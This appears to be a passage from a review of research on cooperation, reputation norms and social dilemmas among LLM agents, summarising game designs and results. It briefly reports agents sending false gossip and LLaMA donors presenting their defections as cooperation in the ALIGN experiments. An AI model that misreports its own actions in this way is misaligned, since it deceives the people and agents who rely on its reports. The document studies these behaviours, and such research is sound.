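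The payoff rule also changes the meaning of "efficiency", a measure Borah borrowed from GovSim that compares the amount taken with the most that agents could take sustainably. In GovSim, unused fish are a waste, but in Borah's game a group earns the most by taking nothing. GPT-4o earned 1,052 points with an efficiency of 0.81, while GPT-5 earned 925 with a perfect efficiency of 1.

In Borah's main experiment, one agent moved last, after seeing what the others took. When this agent could take everything left, only GPT-4o still survived every run, and four of the six models in the main results survived none. GPT-5 was one of those four, although it had survived every run when the agents were equals.

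*Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs GovSim with teams of three and five agents. If the stock still doubles, an agent that leaves a ton of fish in the lake gets back 0.67 tons in the smaller team and 0.4 tons in the larger one, so the dilemma differs somewhat between the two team sizes.

### Groups of up to 256

Most of these studies use between four and seven agents. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests much larger groups by having models write whole strategies as code, as in the earlier work on the prisoner's dilemma. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 "Collective" and 512 "Selfish" strategies for each of three games, for a total of 9,216 programs. The prompts used four synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" for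 "Collective", so that the results would not depend on a single word.

A game lasts 20 rounds. Players either cooperate or defect, and see only how many others cooperated in earlier rounds. With n players, of whom c cooperate, the payoffs per round are:

| Game | A cooperator gets | A defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 2c/n | 2c/n + 1 |
| Collective risk | 2 if at least half cooperate, otherwise 0 | 3 if at least half cooperate, otherwise 1 |
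| Common pool, with stock S | S/2n | S/n |

In the common-pool game, the stock starts at its limit and stays there if everyone cooperates. If everyone defects in the first round, the stock falls to zero and does not grow back.

Willis and colleagues first compared how the programs responded to every possible sequence of opponents' moves in a seven-round, four-player game. Selfish programs from all three models almost always defected in the last round. Gemini's Selfish and Collective programs differed least from each other. Its Selfish programs cooperated more than the other models' Selfish programs, and its Collective programs cooperated less than the other models' Collective programs.

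The researchers then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs, each drawn from a single model, with every possible mix of the two attitudes, and played 200 games for each mix. They measured welfare on a scale from 0 for the lowest possible total payoff to 1 for the highest. Gemini's groups best maintained their welfare as the share of Selfish programs grew, especially in the public goods game. Willis and colleagues attribute this largely to Gemini's Selfish programs being more likely to cooperate in the first round.

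Finally, they simulated 512 users who imitate one another, in groups of 4 or 64. After playing several games, each user compares payoffs with a randomly chosen user and is more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the other earned more. Users can't copy the program itself. The table gives results for 16 games between updates; results with four games were nearly the same.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
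|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 19% | 54% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 10% | 9% | 20% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 63% | 57% | 90% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 14% |

Selfish users clearly dominate the larger groups in all three games. The 23% in the collective-risk game is about what a group scores when everyone defects, so it need not indicate any remaining cooperation. If nobody pays, a group of 64 scores (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or 24%. This is above zero because the lowest total, 33, occurs when the group misses its target by one contributor and 31 players have paid for nothing.

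Welfare can also be high when most users are Selfish. When Willis and colleagues made users more likely to copy whoever earned more, 87% of users in the common-pool game with groups of four ended up with Gemini's Selfish attitude, and welfare reached 94%.

The effect of group size is harder to interpret because the multiplier in the public goods game stays at 2 as the group grows. The marginal return on a contribution therefore falls from 0.5 in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64 and below 0.01 in a group of 256. A player who contributes one unit has a net loss of 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Group size and the incentive to defect change together, so the experiment cannot show which reduces cooperation.

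The other two games have the same problem. In the collective-risk game, a player's contribution matters only if the others are exactly one short of the target. If they all choose at random with equal odds, this happens 38% of the time in a group of four and about 10% in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, one permanent defector among three constant cooperators eventually reduces the stock to 44% of its limit. The defector then takes less per round than it would have by cooperating from the start. With 63 cooperators, the stock stays at 98%, and the defector takes almost twice as much as a cooperator.

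Willis and colleagues do not discuss the falling marginal return. An earlier version of the paper repeated the public goods games between one model's programs with a multiplier of 3 and found very similar results, but the marginal return still falls from 0.75 to 0.05 as groups grow from 4 to 64 players. Keeping it at 0.5 in a group of 64 would require a multiplier of 32, and each player would then receive 32 units under full cooperation instead of 2. To separate the effect of group size from that of the marginal return, researchers would have to vary the group size and the multiplier independently. A fixed multiplier may well be realistic for the case Willis and colleagues have in mind, in which many AI assistants share an online service and any one assistant's restraint hardly matters.

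Group size probably has some effect of its own, because retaliation is harder to organise in larger groups. The paper prints a typical Collective program from each model. Claude's cooperates whenever at least half of its opponents cooperated in the previous round, and GPT's uses almost the same rule. Nearly half of a group of 64 can therefore free-ride without any response from these programs. The threshold for grim trigger rises only from 0.33 to 0.49 between 4 and 64 players, but it does not strictly apply here. The game has a known length of 20 rounds, so backward induction favours defection at every group size.

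Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, but they enlarged the population while keeping groups at six. In a population of six agents, imitation favoured Qwen, which contributed the least relative to its partners. At a risk of 0.9, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were equally common. In a population of 30, imitation at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributes the equal share. Willis and colleagues kept the population at 512 and enlarged the groups instead, so the two sets of results do not conflict.

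## How reputation is modelled

In a large group, players who see only the total contribution cannot tell who is free-riding. Reputation avoids this problem by giving each player a score or label that others can check before deciding whether to help. Researchers usually study reputation with the donation game, in which the donor gives up c to provide the recipient with a benefit b. Players take both roles but rarely meet the same partner twice.

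### From an act to a label

To build a reputation model, researchers must decide who observes each act, how observers turn it into a label, who learns the label, and how donors use it. The rule for turning an act into a label is called the assessment norm. Most models include some donors who always help, defectors who never help, and discriminators who help recipients with a good label and refuse those with a bad one.

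Models differ more in who judges. In *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006), one bystander judges each act, and everyone else adopts the verdict. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), only the recipient rates the donor, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rating joins the donor's public history. In other models, everyone watches and forms a separate opinion. These differences matter because a norm that supports almost full cooperation when everyone agrees on who has a good reputation can support almost none when they disagree.

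### Image scoring

Under the simplest norm, helping improves a player's reputation and refusing harms it, whoever the recipient is. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, gave each player a score that starts at 0, rises by one with every donation and falls by one with every refusal. Each player's strategy is a threshold k, and a donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k. They simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1, whose thresholds ranged from −5 (always help) to 6 (never help). Players had only about 2.5 interactions per generation, and those who earned more left more offspring. After 166 generations, all players had a threshold of 0, so they helped anyone whose score was not negative.

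A simpler version of the model shows when helping pays. The label now depends only on a player's latest act as a donor: good after helping, bad after refusing. Donors know a recipient's label with probability q and otherwise assume that it is good. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator. Helping costs c and secures a good label until the player's next turn as a donor. In a long game where both roles are equally likely, a player is a recipient once, on average, before that turn comes. A bad label would lose the player b on that occasion, but only if the donor knows about it. Helping therefore pays if

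qb > c

If the benefit is five times the cost, donors must know the labels of more than one in five recipients. Shorter games make this condition stricter, because the game may end before the donor becomes a recipient. If w is the probability of another round, the expected number of turns as a recipient falls from 1 to w/(2 − w), and the condition becomes qb × w/(2 − w) > c. With Nowak and Sigmund's payoffs and fully known labels, an average of about 1.2 rounds is enough.

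*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar condition for agents that learn from their own rewards. Cooperation requires γqb > c, where γ is the weight an agent gives to the next round's rewards. With full information (q = 1), this is essentially the condition δb ≥ c from the donation game of Zhu and colleagues.

If the number of observers stays the same, information becomes scarcer in larger groups. When about ten players observed each act, strategies that help newcomers made up 90% of Nowak and Sigmund's population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Increasing the group size also changed the incentive to cooperate, as it does in public goods games with a fixed multiplier.

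### Why image scoring is unstable

When Nowak and Sigmund added occasional mutations, cooperation rose and collapsed in endless cycles. In a population without defectors, everyone has a good score, so discriminators and unconditional helpers act alike and earn the same. Unconditional helpers can then become more common by chance. In the simplified model with a long game, defectors can spread once discriminators make up less than c/(qb) of the population, or one in ten with b = 1, c = 0.1 and q = 1. Cooperation lasted much longer when the researchers left unconditional helpers out of the simulation.

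Image scoring also gives a bad label to a discriminator who refuses a recipient with a bad label. Helping earns a good label whoever the recipient is, so the earlier calculation applies to bad recipients too. If qb > c, a donor does better by helping them than by refusing, and without refusals nothing deters defectors. Geng and colleagues avoid this problem by making their agents always refuse bad recipients and letting them learn only how to treat good ones.

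### Norms that take the recipient into account

The economist Robert Sugden had already proposed a way to avoid this penalty. Under his standing rule, as *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* describes it, everyone starts in good standing and loses it only by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Refusing to help someone who has lost good standing is justified and does not harm the donor's standing.

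Researchers sort norms by how much information they use. Under a first-order norm, such as image scoring, observers consider only what the donor did. Under a second-order norm, they also consider the recipient's label, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own previous label. The next table shows the chance that an observer labels the donor good under each of four norms, for each combination of act and recipient.

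| Norm | Helped a good person | Refused a good person | Helped a bad person | Refused a bad person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shunning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose Ann has a bad label, and Ben, a discriminator with a good label, refuses to help her. Under image scoring, Ben's label becomes bad. If another discriminator, Carl, is the next donor to meet Ben, he refuses Ben and gets a bad label himself. The same thing happens under shunning, but there Ben would have got a bad label even if he had helped Ann. Under simple standing, Ben keeps his good label, as he would have if he had helped Ann, and Carl helps him. Under stern judging, Ben also keeps his good label, but helping Ann would have lowered his payoff and made his label bad.

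The effect on a whole population is large. Suppose that everyone is a discriminator and everyone shares the same labels, that 1% of intended donations fail, and that observers assign the wrong label 1% of the time. A donor who meets a good recipient then gets a good label about 98% of the time. If r is the chance of a good label after refusing a bad recipient, the share h of players with good labels settles where

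h = 0.98h + r(1 − h), so h = r / (0.02 + r)

Under simple standing and stern judging, r is 0.99 and about 98% of players have good labels. Under image scoring and shunning, r is 0.01 and about a third do. Image scoring and shunning produce identical results in such a population because they differ only in how they treat players who help bad recipients, which discriminators never do.

### The leading eight

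In 2004, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched all norms up to the third order for those that could sustain cooperation. They found eight, now known as the "leading eight". If errors are rare, nearly everyone cooperates under these norms and no rare alternative strategy can spread. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues, 2025) lists them all. With two possible labels, a third-order norm has eight entries, one for each combination of the donor's label, the recipient's label and the donor's action. The leading eight agree on five of them. Helping a good recipient always earns a good label, so a bad donor can become good again. Refusing a good recipient always earns a bad label. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good.

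The other three entries are the labels for a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Each label can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. Of these, only simple standing and stern judging ignore the donor's previous label. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight because both assign a bad label for a justified refusal.

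Pacheco and colleagues compared norms by simulating 64 tribes of 64 players. Each tribe had its own norm, and when two tribes came into conflict, the loser's norm shifted towards the winner's. Stern judging was the most successful norm, even though the tribes could have adopted third-order norms. The researchers attribute its success to its clarity, since a donor always has exactly one act that earns a good label. Unconditional helpers, who undermine image scoring, keep their good labels under simple standing but lose them under stern judging whenever they help a bad recipient.

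### How private opinions drift apart

The comparison of norms so far has assumed public reputations, meaning that everyone holds the same opinion of a given player, even when it is mistaken. With private reputations, each person has their own opinions of others. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2022) represents these opinions as a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each person judged. Opinions can differ because someone missed an act, misjudged it or used a different norm.

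Under some norms, a disagreement about one person leads to a disagreement about another. Suppose Dora thinks Ann is good and Eli thinks she is bad. If both then watch Ben decide whether to help Ann, they can disagree about Ben even though they apply the same norm without mistakes.

| Norm | Ben helps Ann | Ben refuses Ann |
|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Both think Ben is good | Both think Ben is bad |
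| Simple standing | Both think Ben is good | Dora thinks he is bad, Eli good |
| Shunning | Dora thinks he is good, Eli bad | Both think Ben is bad |
| Stern judging | Dora thinks he is good, Eli bad | Dora thinks he is bad, Eli good |

Under stern judging, Dora and Eli end up disagreeing about Ben whatever he does. Let D be the chance that two observers disagree about a random player, and u the chance that exactly one of them makes a mistake in judging an act. If both watch every act, the chance that they disagree after the next one is

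D(1 − u) + (1 − D)u

This eventually settles at one half, however small u is. About half of the observers then have a good opinion of any given player and half a bad one, so players who never help receive as much help as anyone else. The norm that best separates helpers from defectors when opinions are public therefore no longer separates them. Under image scoring, by contrast, two observers disagree only when one of them has just made a mistake, which happens about 2% of the time if each errs independently in 1% of judgments.

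In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018), stern judging again led to random labels in simulations with misperceptions in 5% of observations, and its followers considered permanent defectors good half of the time. The researchers then let each of the leading eight compete with unconditional helpers and defectors, with b = 5 and c = 1. Defectors made up more than 99% of the population under both simple standing and stern judging. Simple standing is also weak here because a defector who refuses to help a player with a bad label earns a good one, so defectors easily get good labels once they are common.

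The most successful of the eight was consistent standing, a third-order norm. It differs from stern judging only when both players have bad labels, when the donor must help to earn a good label. Its followers made up 89% of the population, but cooperation rarely exceeded 65% even when they were common.

### The norms of 21 language models

Researchers can find out which norm a language model applies by asking it to judge other people's acts. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, the newest from early 2025. Each prompt gave the model's supposed earlier opinion of a recipient, good or bad, and said whether a donor had helped that person. The model then had to label the donor "good" or "bad". A norm covers four combinations of the recipient's label and the donor's act. Each combination was tested with five wordings,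 240 ordered pairs of names and nine versions of the situation, which made 10,800 prompts per combination and 43,200 in total.

The share of "good" answers gives each entry. These are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Helped good | Refused good | Helped bad | Refused bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.030 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 |
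| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.996 | 0.621 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.961 | 0.000 | 0.461 | 0.007 |
| Grok 2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.723 | 0.506 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.835 |

Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which approved of almost everything. The models disagreed mainly about how to judge someone who helps or refuses a bad person. Phi-3.5 Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were close to image scoring, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B mixed image scoring with shunning, and Grok 2 fit none of the four norms well. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging. In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple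 standing.

Pires and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so the variation comes from the prompts. An entry near one half may therefore come from a model that approved of every refusal in some situations and of none in others. Averaged over all models, approval of refusing a bad person was almost 40% lower when the prompt described a concrete need and stated the cost and benefit than when it was vague. The prompts closest to the donation game thus produced norms closer to image scoring than the overall averages are. Changing the gender or regional origin of the names shifted the entries by up to nearly 10%.

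Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 often declined to judge the donor, especially when the donor had refused to help or the prompt did not state the costs. Pires and colleagues left unreadable answers out of the averages, so for these two models, the averages for donors who refused to help rest disproportionately on the prompts the models answered.

### Cooperation under these norms

Pires and colleagues then simulated what would happen if people adopted a model's judgments. Each of the 100 players always helped, never helped or discriminated, and tended to copy players who earned more. The benefit of helping was five times its cost, and both kinds of error had a rate of 1%. No language model decides whether to help in this simulation, so the results are not comparable with the cooperation rates of models that play games themselves.

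With public reputations, donors helped in about 96% of interactions under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image scoring and 24% under shunning. (The source paper's methods section misprints the four entries for stern judging as 1, 0, 0, 0, which is shunning, but its description in words matches the original definition by Pacheco and colleagues.) *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* describes broadly this order as the consensus of earlier research. Shunning probably does worse than image scoring because unconditional helpers lose their good reputation whenever they help someone with a bad one, which leaves fewer people whom discriminators will help.

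Most of the models have norms between image scoring and simple standing, which support cooperation between 0.5 and 0.75. These values assume that observers always disapprove of refusing a good person, and even a modest departure from this can greatly reduce cooperation. GPT-4o's norm looks close to simple standing but supports little cooperation, because the model approved of about one in five such refusals.

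Cooperation fails completely with Llama 2 7B because the expected gain from helping is smaller than the cost. Glynatsi and colleagues show that a good label is worth one extra benefit b in a population of discriminators with a second-order norm, and here b is five times the cost of helping. Helping a good recipient raises the chance of a good label only from 0.849 to 1, so the expected gain is 0.151 × 5, or about 0.76, times the cost.

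The ranking changes when reputations are private. Llama 3.3 70B's norm supported the most cooperation of the 21 when reputations were public, but almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku's norm supported moderate cooperation in both cases. A benchmark that scores models by the cooperation their norms sustain would rank Llama above Claude if the simulated people share their opinions, and below it if they don't.

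Real groups are usually somewhere between sharing one opinion of each player and forming opinions independently. Pires and colleagues represent this with gossip, in which a randomly chosen player adopts someone else's opinion. After as many exchanges as there are players, disagreement falls to 1/e of its original level, or about 37%.

They also tried to steer four of the models with extra instructions. In one, they told the model that its opinion could affect whether others help in future and that the goal was to maximise cooperation. All four moved towards image scoring. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, approved more often of helping bad people (0.869, up from 0.620) and less often of refusing to help them (0.443, down from 0.699). This may be a good change when opinions are private. When they are public, image scoring supports less cooperation than simple standing or stern judging, so the instruction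 could reduce cooperation. In another, they asked models to consider what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as the model did. With this instruction, Llama 3.1 8B approved of helping a good person in 1.8% of cases, down from 84.7%.

Judging acts in a group is harder still, because some members may have good labels and others bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the leading eight norms to public goods games. For groups of three, the paper identified 128 norms that keep cooperation high even when the multiplier is barely above 1. Under all of them, players should contribute when both other members are good, and a good player may withhold a contribution when exactly one of the others is bad. When Wei and colleagues gave language models richer information about the group, the models' norms shifted towards punishing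 bad members by withholding contributions, but did not fully follow the rule shared by the 128 norms.

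## Reputation games played by language models

The models that Pires and colleagues tested judged other people's actions but never had to give anything up themselves. When models play a reputation game for points, researchers must choose what each player learns about a stranger. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) showed donors a short chain of past donations. Zhu and colleagues' system, ALIGN, let recipients send public messages about donors. In the reputation games of *CoopEval*, Tewolde and colleagues showed players the recent record of each player they met. The three designs also differ in other ways that affect cooperation.

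| | Vallinder and Hughes | Zhu and colleagues | Tewolde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a player learns about a stranger | Its latest donation, and up to two earlier ones by other players | Everything recipients have said about it | Its last three rounds, in one version with its partners' records too |
| Source of the information | Software | Other players, who may lie | Software |
| Benefit per unit of cost | 2 | 5 | 2 (in the prisoner's dilemma) |
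| End of the game | After 12 rounds, unannounced | After 36 rounds, described as infinite | 80% chance of another round |
| Players | Copies of one model | Copies of one model | Different models |
| Can a pair meet again? | No | No | Yes |

### A chain of past donations

In Vallinder and Hughes's game, 12 agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds. A donor may give up any amount, and the recipient gets twice as much. Agents alternate between the two roles. Before the game, each agent writes a one-sentence strategy, which the software repeats in every later prompt. The six richest agents survive to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Each run lasts ten generations.

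A donor sees its own and the recipient's holdings, along with the chain of earlier donations. In one printed prompt, the donor learns that the recipient gave 60% of its units to a second player in round 3, the second player had given 50% to a third in round 2, and the third had given 50% to a fourth in round 1. The donor sees only one act by the recipient, but the rest of the chain can help interpret it, since a small donation may be fair if it went to a player who had also given little. Vallinder and Hughes chose the chain as the least information that would let a norm of justified refusal emerge.

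Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with the most units, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, so the ranking is out of date. Only Claude's average clearly rose over the generations, though its runs varied widely. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by the average number of units at the end, which greatly magnifies differences in generosity. If all donors always give everything, the average rises from 10 to 15 in the first round and then doubles in each of the other 11:

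15 × 2¹¹ = 30,720

If all donors always give half, the average ends at about 394, or 1.3% of that maximum.

Claude's strategies became quite elaborate. One from the tenth generation opens with a donation of 62%. Each later donation is a weighted average of the three donations in the chain, with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own, plus 19 percentage points. If all three players gave half, the donor gives 69%. If the recipient gave nothing, the donor gives 25%.

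This strategy does not excuse justified refusals. If the recipient's previous partner had given little, the weighted average falls, so the recipient gets less. Under simple standing, that partner's stinginess would have excused a small donation from the recipient to them. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the chain from three donations to one, Claude's cooperation grew less over the generations, and Gemini's no longer grew. They suggest that with the longer chain, agents can either follow more complex norms or learn how generous the population is. Claude's strategy fits the second explanation better.

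In another version, donors could spend units to take away twice as many from the recipient. Claude's final holdings rose substantially, Gemini's fell substantially and GPT-4o's changed little. Gemini punished in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o in 1.65% and Claude in 0.06%, or about four times across all five runs. The threat of punishment alone may have made Claude's agents more generous, but with so few runs, the increase could also be due to chance.

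### When gossip can support cooperation

ALIGN's main test is a donation game in which a donor can give up 1 point so that the recipient gains 5. Nine agents play 36 rounds, so every pair meets exactly once, and each agent is a donor four times. Only the recipient sees what the donor did. It then writes a public message in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical. Donors can read every earlier message. The prompt describes the agents as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and includes a warning to donors that messages may affect how others treat them later.

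Cooperation cannot be a subgame-perfect equilibrium of this game if only the donor and recipient know what happened. Zhu and colleagues argue that public messages can make cooperation such an equilibrium in an endless game, at the same threshold of c/b as a fully visible record. If the players know which round is last, backward induction rules out cooperation even when everyone sees every act.

The proof for public messages omits one case. In the proof, players truthfully report whether a donor gave, and they refuse to help anyone who has ever been reported for defecting. Suppose a donor with a clean record meets a reported defector. Under this strategy, the donor should refuse, but the recipient would truthfully report the refusal, and the donor would lose all future help. As with image scoring, the donor does better by helping, so the threat to refuse defectors is not credible.

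The result still holds if recipients report a judgment of the donor instead of only what the donor did. Under stern judging, for example, they would call a donor good for refusing a bad recipient, and the same threshold would apply. A recipient's message affects only the donor's reputation, so the recipient gains nothing by either lying or being honest.

### Results with and without gossip

The next table shows cooperation rates in per cent for three of the eight models that Zhu and colleagues tested, and the average for all eight. The discount factor is 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

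| Version of the game | DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking | LLaMA 4 Maverick | GPT-4o Mini | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gossip | 0 | 0 | 36 | 6 |
| Gossip | 100 | 94 | 99 | 86 |
| Gossip, 36 rounds announced | 0 | 54 | 96 | 19 |
| Gossip, discount factor 0.5 | 80 | 1 | 100 | 66 |
| Gossip, discount factor 0.1 | 0 | 24 | 100 | 32 |
| Gossip, donors also report their own acts | 100 | 15 | 92 | 58 |
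| Signal of 1 or 0 with an agreed meaning | 100 | 81 | 100 | 77 |
| Signal of 1 or 0 without an agreed meaning | 82 | 10 | 99 | 43 |
| Gossip, both players choose at once | 100 | 17 | 95 | 65 |

Gossip raised the average cooperation rate from 6% to 86%. Announcing the last round lowered it to 19%, and almost all the remaining cooperation came from GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick. Cooperation can be an equilibrium in this game at a discount factor of 0.5 but not at 0.1, because the threshold c/b is 0.2. DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking responded much as it should in theory, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost regardless of the incentives.

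Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them, whereas chat models often cooperate even when it does not. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek-V3.1, which they tested with and without thinking. At a discount factor of 0.1, it cooperated 0% of the time with thinking and 27% without. When both players chose at once and cooperation could benefit them, it cooperated 100% of the time with thinking and 68% without. The division is less clear for other models. Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which the paper counts as reasoning models, cooperated in 73% and 69% of rounds with ordinary gossip, less often than three of the four chat models.

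A model's score in one version of the game can be a poor predictor of its score in another. LLaMA 4 Maverick cooperated in 94% of decisions when players took turns as donor, but in only 17% when both players chose at the same time. Both games used the same cost, benefit and discount factor, though the second had only five agents, who each met four partners.

The main prompts also explained how to check whether a strategy is an equilibrium, which might have pushed models towards cooperation. Removing this explanation lowered the average only from 86% to 83%, so it was not the main cause.

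A signal with an agreed meaning produced most of the cooperation that gossip did. Zhu and colleagues argue that such signals cannot fully replace open-ended messages, because four of the eight models cooperated less with signals, by 13 to 33 percentage points. But each result rests on five runs, with standard errors of up to 24 points for these four models, and the other four cooperated at least 99% of the time with the signal alone. The evidence that agreeing on the signal's meaning matters is stronger. Without that agreement, average cooperation fell from 77% to 43%.

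### Defectors and false gossip

To test whether agents could isolate a free rider, Zhu and colleagues added one that always defected and sent no messages. The other agents helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In a harder test, two attackers always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the attackers.

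Some ordinary agents sent false messages too. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agent praised a defector for cooperating, and a Qwen agent accused a cooperator of defecting. Agents could check such claims only against other messages and their own experience.

Cooperation fell more when donors could describe their own acts, even though recipients could still contradict them. It dropped from 69% to 0% for Qwen, from 73% to 22% for Kimi and from 94% to 15% for LLaMA. LLaMA's donors reported their acts truthfully in only 15% of rounds, so they presented nearly all their defections as cooperation. One Qwen donor reasoned that later players might not know whom to believe when two reports conflicted. The other five models still cooperated more than 70% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with thinking always cooperated and told the truth.

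### The objection to games with a fixed end

Zhu and colleagues criticise Vallinder and Hughes for using a game of fixed length, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The concern is serious, because cooperation falls sharply when ALIGN's prompt announces the last round. But Vallinder and Hughes never told their agents how many rounds they would play, so the agents could not reason backwards from the last one. ALIGN's "infinite" games also stopped after a fixed number of rounds that the agents did not know. The objection therefore applies much less to Vallinder and Hughes's design than to designs that announce the last round.

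They also object that the software gives donors access to other players' interactions, which agents in a decentralised system might not have. This is a fair concern about whether the results would transfer, since Vallinder and Hughes's agents never have to judge whether the chain is true.

Ren and colleagues introduced the RepuNet system in 2025. According to Zhu and colleagues, its agents keep explicit reputation scores, update them after encounters and gossip, and use them to decide whether to stay connected to one another. A defector can therefore lose all its partners, whereas in the other three designs the software assigns partners. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet includes some altruistic agents from the start. So its cooperation rates cannot show whether purely self-interested agents would start cooperating on their own.

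### Reported histories in CoopEval

*CoopEval* compares reputation with other ways of supporting cooperation. Its six players are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning and Gemini 3 Flash without it. They play the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, the traveller's dilemma and a trust game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each player gets that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore wants to name a number just below the other's, until both name 2. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the proceeds.

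Players in the reputation games change partners at random after every round. In the simpler version, they see what the new partner and its opponents did in the partner's last three rounds, and how many points each got. The detailed version also shows the earlier records of those opponents, and then of their opponents, within the same three-round limit.

Players can let a mediator choose their moves. A good mediator for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one delegates, so delegating never scores less than defecting. Contracts transfer points between players depending on their moves. If a defector must give the other player 2 points, cooperating scores higher whatever the other player does. The models propose mediators and contracts and vote on them. A contract takes effect only if everyone accepts it, and the software then enforces it.

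The table gives average payoffs on *CoopEval*'s 0-to-1 welfare scale. The columns for the separate games come from rescaling the published payoffs.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
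| Reputation, detailed | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Reputation helped in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but hardly at all in the traveller's dilemma. All models except the two Gemini players defected or undercut in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and traveller's dilemma. Their later partners saw these records and had little reason to cooperate.

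Tewolde and colleagues contrast the weak results for reputation with a 2001 experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues, in which people gave more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. The comparison is loose, because people in that experiment passed on help they had received rather than rewarding others for a good reputation.

### Why more detail did not help

In theory, the detailed records should help players cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with complete records, players can sustain cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium by following Sugden's standing rule. For the simpler records, they prove this only for a Nash equilibrium, in which players might not want to carry out their threats. In both experiments, however, players saw only three rounds.

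The detailed records are also hard to read. In the example Tewolde and colleagues print, 14 entries describe only six different matches, one of which appears four times. They suggest that the information, or the way it was presented, may have done more harm than good. They also note that people often judge others by simple rules based only on what someone did.

Another possible reason is that the models had little use for details that might excuse a defection, because they nearly always punished a bad record and did not reward a good one. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet.

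These findings may be compatible with the benefit of a longer chain in Vallinder and Hughes's game. Their chain contains at most three donations, with no repeats, and their agents decide in advance how to use it. In *CoopEval*, nearly two thirds of the gap between the two versions comes from the trust game, so the extra detail made much less difference in the other games.

### Why shorter games scored higher

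Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability in the prisoner's dilemma. A lower probability makes a good reputation less valuable, so cooperation should fall. With the simpler records, it rose instead:

| Continuation probability | Expected rounds | Score, simpler records | Score, detailed records |
|---|---|---|---|
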